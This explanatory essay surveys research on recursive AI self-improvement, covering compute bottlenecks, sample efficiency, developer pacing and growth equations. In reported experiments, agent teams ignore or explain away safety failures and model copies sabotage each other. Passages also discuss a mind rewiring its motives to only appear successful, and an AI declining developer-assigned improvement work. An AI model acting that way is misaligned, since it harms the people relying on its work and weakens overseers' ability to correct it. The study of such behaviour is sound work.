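Most jobs have no such automatic check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting proposals and two software projects (a system for prioritizing patients with possible sepsis and a news recommender). The teams behaved less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, where members of a group tend to leave a problem to each other. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety failures in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they came across.

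Putting one agent in charge of safety reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements. Having the agents criticize each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. More capable models were not consistently better. Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, showed the largest gap between a team and a single agent on one task and the smallest on another.

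The mathematical agents did check each other. On the last day of the Fermat project, one agent approved a lemma after arguing through a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found that the lemma was false, before anyone spent time trying to prove it. These agents may have caught the error because checking statements was a regular part of their job, whereas in Srinivasan and colleagues' tasks an agent had to decide to check on its own.

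Human organizations also have trouble dividing work as they grow, and copies of an AI system can have the same trouble. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents wrote a computer game. With older models, the share of contributions that made it into the shared program fell steeply as teams grew, because the agents' changes conflicted. Most of the newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its work accepted, though its games, like all the others, were bad.

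Copies also lack variety. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the program the same name. That is harmless, but agents that choose the same names may also make the same mistakes. If so, ten copies are a much weaker check on a claim than ten people with different training.

Sotala and Bostrom expected copies to avoid the conflicts of interest found in human groups. Bostrom's "copy clan" consists of nearly identical programs that share a goal, and experiments show that avoiding conflict depends heavily on that shared goal. Anthropic's researchers told three copies of the same model to convert one program, each into a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while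 most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested groups of simulated users who shared a resource such as a budget. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

Sotala hoped that digital minds might also avoid human errors in reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all knew favored the wrong one. Each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts pointed to the right answer. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17 to 36 percent of the time, because they relied on what everyone already knew, as human groups do. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached about 85 percent, so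 this weakness may not last.

### Access to its own code

Sotala observed in 2012 that copying a mind depends on having enough hardware, while nearly all the other advantages of software depend on how easily someone can understand and modify the mind. This has held up well. Developers can copy a model and run it faster without knowing how it works inside. They would need that knowledge to trade skills between models or design a new mental module, and both remain largely hypothetical. Sotala discusses one such module proposed by Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex" that would perceive the structure of a program as directly as people see shapes. Developers have instead made models good at programming by training them on a great deal of code.

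The best-known argument for self-improvement relies on an AI system's access to its own code. Sotala points out that this access is useful only if the system understands its design well enough to know which changes make sense. Loosemore treats this understanding as the one absolute requirement for an intelligence explosion. Many people could not do AI research, so a system with average human abilities might not be able to improve itself either.

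Part of a language model's "code", the programs that train and run it, is ordinary software that engineers and AI agents can read, edit and test. Better software can greatly improve performance. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. People made those improvements, on one narrow kind of problem, but the gains show that programs that already work can still be very inefficient.

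The weights are much harder to improve by hand. Anyone with the file can read and instantly change any number in it. But the numbers have no labels, a single piece of knowledge may involve many of them, and researchers can explain only parts of how they produce a model's answers. A model can't observe its own weights as it uses them to think, much as people can't observe their own neurons. If someone gives it the file, it faces the same billions of unexplained numbers as a human researcher.

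This ignorance doesn't rule out improvement. Sotala notes Loosemore's 2007 argument that it may be impossible to work out a mind's overall behavior from the rules its parts follow. Improvement would then be slower, but people or AI systems could still make progress by systematically trying related designs. AI developers do much of their work this way. They change the training data or a setting, train the model and test the result, often without fully knowing why one version is better.

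Software makes trial and error far easier than biology does. A developer can keep the original, change a thousand copies, each in a different way, and delete the ones that get worse, which no surgeon can do with a brain. Researchers have let AI agents try changes to their own scaffolds. But the tests have to be good, because a change can cause problems that appear only later. In Sotala's most worrying example, a mind alters its own motives so that it only seems to be achieving its goals, and it may then no longer want to repair the fault.

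Trial and error also takes less time for AI systems. Testing a small change to a scaffold may take only minutes. Testing a change to how a large model learns can require another training run of several months, but that is still dozens of times faster than the two decades or so that parents and schools wait to see how a new way of raising children turns out.

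## What limits do AI systems face instead?

Testing changes to a large model takes chips as well as time, and factories can only make chips so fast. AI systems may also run short of examples to learn from, or have to wait for real-world results that come slowly. Improvement may also stop because someone, possibly the AI system itself, decides that it should.

### Compute

Compute is the computing power developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 on the final training runs of models it released, and the other 90 percent on experiments. Researchers need so many experiments because they can rarely predict from theory which changes to a model will help. If AI systems came up with ten times as many ideas, most might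 have to wait until chips were available to test them.

How much this matters depends on how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists approach such questions with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. The usual one here is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *Y* is the pace of research, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labor (human or AI), and ^ means "to the power of". The halves give both inputs equal weight, which is an assumption. The number ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists often convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will use σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. When it is below 1, they are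 complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on the pace of research, however much labor there is.

Suppose research runs at a pace of 1 with one unit of each input, and the company then adds labor but no compute.

| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
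| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A tenfold rise in labor makes research 4.6 times as fast when the inputs substitute well, and no faster when they can't substitute at all. In the middle rows, the same rise makes research 3.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and 2.4 times as fast at 0.71, a difference that a company could easily miss. With a thousand times the labor, research is more than six times as fast at an elasticity of 1 as at 0.71. Early speedups may therefore be a poor guide to where the ceiling is.

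Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They gathered wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and estimates of compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per researcher. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

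But the models were growing too. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, the relevant measure is how many experiments of that size a company can afford, and the price of each rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these "frontier experiments" instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the bottom row of the table. They show that when the elasticity is below 1, software improvements alone can produce an explosion only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

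So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had one news report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, although the second estimate is supposed to depend on that number. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the 90 percent that Cunningham and colleagues cite, unless much of what OpenAI counted as training was really experimentation. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently as a check, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the result qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line. Crossing that line may matter less in practice than it seems to, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 puts the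 ceiling at about 325 times the starting pace. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the pair's findings as inconclusive.

Others have borrowed estimates from elsewhere in the economy. The research group Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labor and capital, which would limit AI research to roughly six times its present pace. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that such figures carry over:

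- In the data behind them, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more.
- They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.
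- More efficient software makes experiments cheaper, so the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips doesn't.
- A ceiling of six seems too low. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop the hopeless ones early and optimize every part of the process.

Davidson also replies to the argument from frontier experiments. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because total compute grew enormously over the same period.

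The point about the low ceiling rests on judgment, and Davidson concedes that a skeptic could accept such a ceiling. Davidson's preferred range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, or elasticities of 0.83 to 1. The two ends of that range already differ by a factor of three in the table once labor has grown a thousandfold. Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't block an explosion in its early stages but might well later. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone could achieve within a year what would otherwise take a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

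AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers the case where AI systems learn to do more kinds of research task but need as much compute for each as before. A fixed stock of chips then has to cover more kinds of task, so each kind gets less compute. AI systems that can do everything a researcher does may therefore add little until they also need less compute. Companies are already shifting chips toward running AI systems for research. OpenAI, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, says the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026.

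Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Doubling the compute doubles every ceiling in the table. As long as the supply of chips, electricity and money kept growing, a company limited entirely by compute could therefore still speed up its research considerably from one year to the next, but not from one week to the next.

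### Learning from examples and from use

Models need vast training runs partly because they learn little from each example. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, so the models were trained on around 50,000 times as many.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. They learned about more subjects than any person studies, and they had none of the sights, sounds and physical experience that help a child make sense of words. A child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Even so, a gap of 50,000 is large enough to remain after large corrections for these differences. People still have far higher sample efficiency, the term researchers use for how much a learner gains from each example.

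Where examples are plentiful, the gap mainly costs money, because a developer can buy more chips and train the model on more text. The gap is a more serious obstacle where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or the habits of a particular company. Some examples are also scarce in AI research. Researchers develop a sense of which ideas will work at full scale partly by seeing how large training runs turn out, and even a leading company completes only a limited number of those. If an AI system needed thousands of such results to develop the same judgment, it would have to wait a long time or learn from smaller runs, whose lessons might not apply at full scale.

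Developers can get around a shortage of data by having the model produce its own, through attempts at problems that a computer can mark, or by finding methods that learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the possible bottlenecks on AI progress, but they also cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argued that most progress in algorithms has come from using data more efficiently. If that continues, the shortage could ease as AI research advances.

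Models also keep almost nothing of what they learn on the job. They can learn quickly within a single session. A model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing a handful of examples, about as few as a person would need. But models lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting skills throughout a working life, as people do.

In late 2026, the usual substitute is still notes kept by a scaffold. These work well for facts and decisions, but less well for skills that people can't put into words, such as an experienced programmer's sense that a piece of code will cause trouble. The model also has to reread the notes each time, which uses compute and some of the limited amount of text it can consider at once.

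Developers could in principle update a model's weights every night with whatever it had learned that day. The best-known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier learning when it is trained on new material. Mixing in older material reduces the loss but makes each update more expensive. Another difficulty is that one set of weights usually serves many customers, who may not want their documents to influence the answers others get. A model whose weights changed daily would also need daily safety testing.

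For now, most lasting learning happens when the developer trains a new model, using data that may include records of what earlier models did. This limits a hospital that wants an AI system to learn its routines more than it limits an AI company, which can train its next model on its own agents' work. Nothing known about neural networks makes this weakness permanent, and an AI system that was good at research might help to remove it. But anyone who forecasts rapid gains in every occupation has to assume either that someone will solve continual learning or that notes and retraining will be enough.

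### Feedback from the world

More efficient learning can't supply a fact that nobody has observed. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard's objection to very rapid self-improvement starts from this limit. Knowledge of the world comes from interacting with it, and faster thinking doesn't speed up the world's responses. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person can't make a tree grow faster, so it would spend nearly all its time waiting.

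Greater intelligence doesn't remove the need for new observations. Suppose two theories about a drug fit all the existing data equally well, but only one predicts liver damage after five years of use. A brilliant reasoner might notice the disagreement sooner and think of a quicker test, perhaps on liver cells in a dish. But rewriting its own code won't show which theory is right, because that takes an observation on which the theories differ.

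Sotala replies that a great deal of interaction has already taken place, and that people have recorded much of it. An AI system that can read the records of millions of patients doesn't have to watch patients for thirty years. It can also create experience by self-play, which means practicing against copies of itself. In 2017, for example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the earlier program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

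Both parts of the reply have a limit. Self-play worked for Go because the rules define the game completely, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for a human body or a national economy, and a system that practiced in a poor simulation would learn how the simulation behaves rather than how the real body or economy does. Records contain only what somebody thought worth measuring, and medical records often don't show what would have happened under a different treatment. Hibbard's objection is therefore weak for games and mathematics, considerably stronger for medicine, and strongest for fields where the important results take years to appear and few people have kept records.

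Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, takes up the same problem in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are, meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when there is already plenty. At some point, other factors limit progress. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace. Some sciences lack data, as particle physics does without a larger accelerator. Some systems are chaotic, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't predict them far ahead. Clinical trials depend on laws and on people's willingness to take part, and physics sets absolute limits. Amodei expects intelligence to provide ways around many of these obstacles in time, such as experiments that give an answer sooner.

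Amodei estimated that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a speedup of about ten times. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thought that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. A tenfold speedup would be extraordinary, but it is small for a workforce that might number in the millions and think many times faster than people. The speedup isn't larger mainly because of the time spent waiting for things other than thinking.

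AI research is unusual because its subject is inside a computer. An experiment on a model doesn't have to wait for cells to divide or patients to volunteer, and more chips can make it finish sooner, so the speed of feedback depends largely on compute. AI systems might improve very quickly at building AI while their knowledge of medicine or farming still grew only as fast as trials and harvests allowed.

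### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

An AI system with all the chips, data and feedback it needed might still decide against improving itself. In May 2023, the heads of the three leading AI companies and many researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI would have much the same reason for caution. Like the people who build AI, it couldn't be sure that something more capable than itself would share its goals, and a successor that didn't could stop it from getting what it wants.

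Salib argues that a system faces the same danger if it modifies itself instead of building a separate successor. If a modification changes the system's goals, the modified system will try to keep its new goals rather than restore the old ones. The original system would therefore need to spot the change just before it happened and stop there. Salib doubts that it could, unless it already understood in detail how the numbers inside a model give rise to goals, which human researchers don't.

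The order in which abilities appear matters to this argument. An AI that learned to improve itself before it understood the danger would go ahead and do it. Salib told Lawfare's podcast that if the understanding comes first, recursive self-improvement should be somewhat less dangerous than people usually suppose. An AI that knew how to pass on its goals reliably would have no reason to hold back.

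*Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposing view that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with nearly any goal. Salib can accept this and still say that the risk outweighs the benefit. But some improvements carry very little of that risk. A system that runs on more or faster chips has the same weights and presumably the same goals. It could also rewrite the software that runs it and prove mathematically that the new version gives identical answers. A system with simple goals might find it much easier to pass them on than people find it to write down human values.

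Selection could also favor less cautious AI systems. If some systems care about preserving their goals and others don't, the ones that don't will improve first, and the cautious ones may then have to choose between improving and being left behind.

The most practical objection to Salib's argument is that the decision to slow down is currently mostly up to people. Developers decide when to train a new model, and they assign AI agents to help. A model that refused would be a faulty product, and its developer would probably retrain it or use another. The argument applies best to a system that has stable goals of its own and the freedom to act on them. If such a system existed, its caution could slow self-improvement.

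### Developers who slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to other work, including alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend). The purpose of the delay was to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights against theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

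Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run, which Amodei describes as substantial, will probably slow progress by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind that figure slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is so low because Anthropic has not delayed its research. Its researchers and their AI agents can keep looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

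A delay might do more if it interrupted the loop in which each model helps to build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits, if kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For waits of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and about three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

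In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best existing AI model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These estimates agree fairly well with Lifland's, but both use the same takeoff model, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

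The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Longer delays are technically easy, since a company only has to leave its chips idle or use them for something else, but competition makes them difficult. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore wants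 AI research to pause while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On either view, a company that waited alone for longer than its lead would mainly change who reached the next level of capability first.

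## Does each improvement make the next one come sooner?

Scarce chips, slow feedback and deliberate delays all affect how fast AI research goes. Whether the research also speeds itself up depends on how much each improvement helps find the next one. Yudkowsky called this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and introduced it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

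When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Each neutron leads to an average of *k* new neutrons. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

Yudkowsky used *k* to classify views about AI. A *k* below 1 corresponds to an "intelligence fizzle". A *k* slightly above 1 gives an "intelligence combustion", in which AI systems gradually take over more of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up. In one forecast by Robin Hanson, the world economy would then take between a month and a year to double. A *k* far above 1 gives an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system reinvests its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

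An intelligence explosion would differ from a reactor in that each doubling would have to come sooner than the one before. With a constant *k* above 1, a reactor's doublings all take the same time, as they did in Chicago.

### More researchers, harder problems

Eth and Davidson (2025) use a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to explain what it takes for each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Suppose a fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. But the easiest ideas have been used, so the next doubling takes more papers.

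Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two AI researchers need three months for the second, and four need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and an endless series of them would fit into eight months. Every doubling takes the same time if the number of papers needed doubles each time, because it then grows as fast as the workforce.

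Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones (not the Jones who wrote about the burden of knowledge) proposed in 1995 for the economy as a whole:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can produce, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

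The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort, since people working at the same time often get in each other's way or have the same idea. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as the software improves. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain halves each time efficiency quadruples.

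Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labor is the compute that runs them, *C*, multiplied by their efficiency, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, only *A* changes on the right-hand side. The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, so growth speeds up when *r* is above 1. When research effort grows steadily, *r* is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Economists can therefore estimate *r* from the work of human researchers, before AI systems take over that work.

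Some papers, including Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, use *r* for the whole exponent of *A*, 1 + λ − β. This exponent and the ratio λ/β pass 1 at the same point but can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, for example, the ratio is 3 and the exponent is 1.4. From here on, *r* means the ratio.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and β is 0.5. In this model each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which gives the following results.

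| λ | *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 90 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.9 months | 22 months | 167 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart at first, because the second doubling takes less than two months longer in the slowest case than in the fastest. Later, any number of further doublings would fit within 15 years of the start in the top row, while each doubling in the bottom row takes longer than the one before.

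*r* is unlikely to be exactly 1 by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might hold growth close to steady by limiting AI research when progress seemed too fast and relaxing the limits when it seemed too slow. Many countries did something similar with Covid restrictions, which kept the number of people each patient infected near 1 for long periods.

Progress can start fast even if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that AI systems able to do all AI research double the efficiency of AI software in their first month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but the first five take only about 300 days in total and make the software 32 times as efficient. They think this is roughly how much the best AI systems were already gaining each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The systems in this scenario would start out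 far more capable, however.

If *r* is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fifth less than five. These figures assume that AI researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If λ were 0.5 and *r* still 3, each doubling would take 79 percent as long as the one before, instead of 63 percent. *r* determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, and duplicated effort makes either change more gradual.

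### Estimating *r* from human research

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and total effort every 13 months, *r* is about 1.4.

Eth and Davidson rely most on image recognition, where the computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also give Epoch's central estimates for four other kinds of software.

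| Software | What it does | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers | Find out whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns from the results of its own attempts | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | Identifies what is in a picture | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | Finds the best plan within given limits | 1.1 |
| Chess engines | Play chess | 0.8 |

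From this and other evidence, Eth and Davidson estimate that *r* for AI software is roughly 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which a software-only explosion would lack. The lower range includes values well above and below 1, so it supports their claim that an explosion is plausible but is also consistent with progress slowing down.

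Software seems unusually easy to improve. For the American economy as a whole, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found an *r* of about 0.32, which means research effort has to double about three times to double productivity once.

In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI interprets its results more cautiously and gives the most weight to chess, because the records are much better. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is open to everyone, and its developers measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have helped the program equally, and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. The estimate was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, only about one standard error below the dividing line.

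For the other four kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement, which amounts to a single data point each. Two of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for the equation, which concerns the computing power needed to run AI researchers after training. The image recognition estimate measures the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how many examples a system needs.

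Language models matter most here, but the data on them are no better. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Epoch's Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill first measured effort by the number of published papers on language processing, and their central estimate of *r* was above 1. But this count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which modern language models depend on and which came in large part from research on image recognition.

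Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They estimated continuous annual growth rates of 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because they guessed that it takes about two thirds of research spending. Effort then grew at a rate of 1.15, which makes *r* about 0.96. Switching to an equally reasonable measure of effort thus moved the estimate from above 1 to below it. This measure is also incomplete, because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate.

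If experiment compute then stopped growing while AI labor multiplied, only labor, which makes up a third of the effort, would feed back into faster research. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would divide *r* by three, putting all their estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models below 1. The reduction would be smaller if better software also made experiments need less compute, as Davidson expects.

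### How far the equation can be trusted

Even a precise estimate of *r* would describe research done by people, under conditions very unlike an intelligence explosion. Jones designed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas in an intelligence explosion research labor would grow tenfold or more within a few years.

The equation also puts no limit on how much work can happen at once. With enough researchers, it gives almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some ideas depend on earlier results. Eth and Davidson defend their formula partly by analogy with transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a steady percentage each time total production doubled, but they acknowledge that it could be wrong and that an error in it could overturn their analysis.

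Another problem is that most of these models describe a growing number of AI systems, while people who worry about an intelligence explosion mainly have smarter systems in mind. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early and weak language model, would probably have little effect on the world. Eth and Davidson count a gain in ability as one doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. This makes the units consistent, but nobody has much data on how many average researchers a brilliant one is worth. Brilliant AI researchers might raise *r* a good deal. But if intelligence has been growing more slowly than efficiency, an equation written in terms of intelligence would have a lower *r*.

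Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments than analyze the same records again. A company could randomly give groups of its researchers different amounts of compute and compare how many useful ideas each group found. It could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They don't expect these experiments to settle the matter, partly because tests at full scale would cost as much as training a leading model.

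Forecasters have made estimates without such data. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The criticism seems fair, since the equations show which guesses matter but don't make them more accurate.

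### The loop runs in steps

When *r* is above 1 and nothing else changes, the equation's solution grows past every finite level of efficiency before a certain date, so its graph has a vertical asymptote. In the earlier example with λ at 0.6, that date is about 15 years after the start. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. But a model that wrongly predicts infinite efficiency can still be right about a long period of accelerating growth before that date.

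Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain went back into research immediately. In practice, an AI system has to find an improvement, and a developer has to build it into a successor, before the successor can find the next one. The generation time is the length of one such cycle.

If the generation time never changes, a vertical asymptote is impossible, however large the gains become. Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and increases each year by its own square. Over the next five years it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If the same rule applied continuously, ability would reach infinity after one year. With yearly steps it stays finite, because there is a finite number of steps before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

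A vertical asymptote therefore requires generation times to shrink toward zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two years. If the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year and so on, they also shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. The gain in each round matters much less, and can even shrink from round to round, as long as the total gain has no upper limit.

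The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind in 1985. In it, AI systems take over the work of doubling the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes half a year. However many doublings follow, they all finish within four years of the start. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of the work and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

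Fermi's reactor shows how much generation time can matter. About 0.6 percent of its neutrons came out late, from the decay of fragments of split atoms, and the reaction could not grow until they arrived. Yudkowsky notes that if *k* had been the same but all the neutrons had come out immediately, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did.

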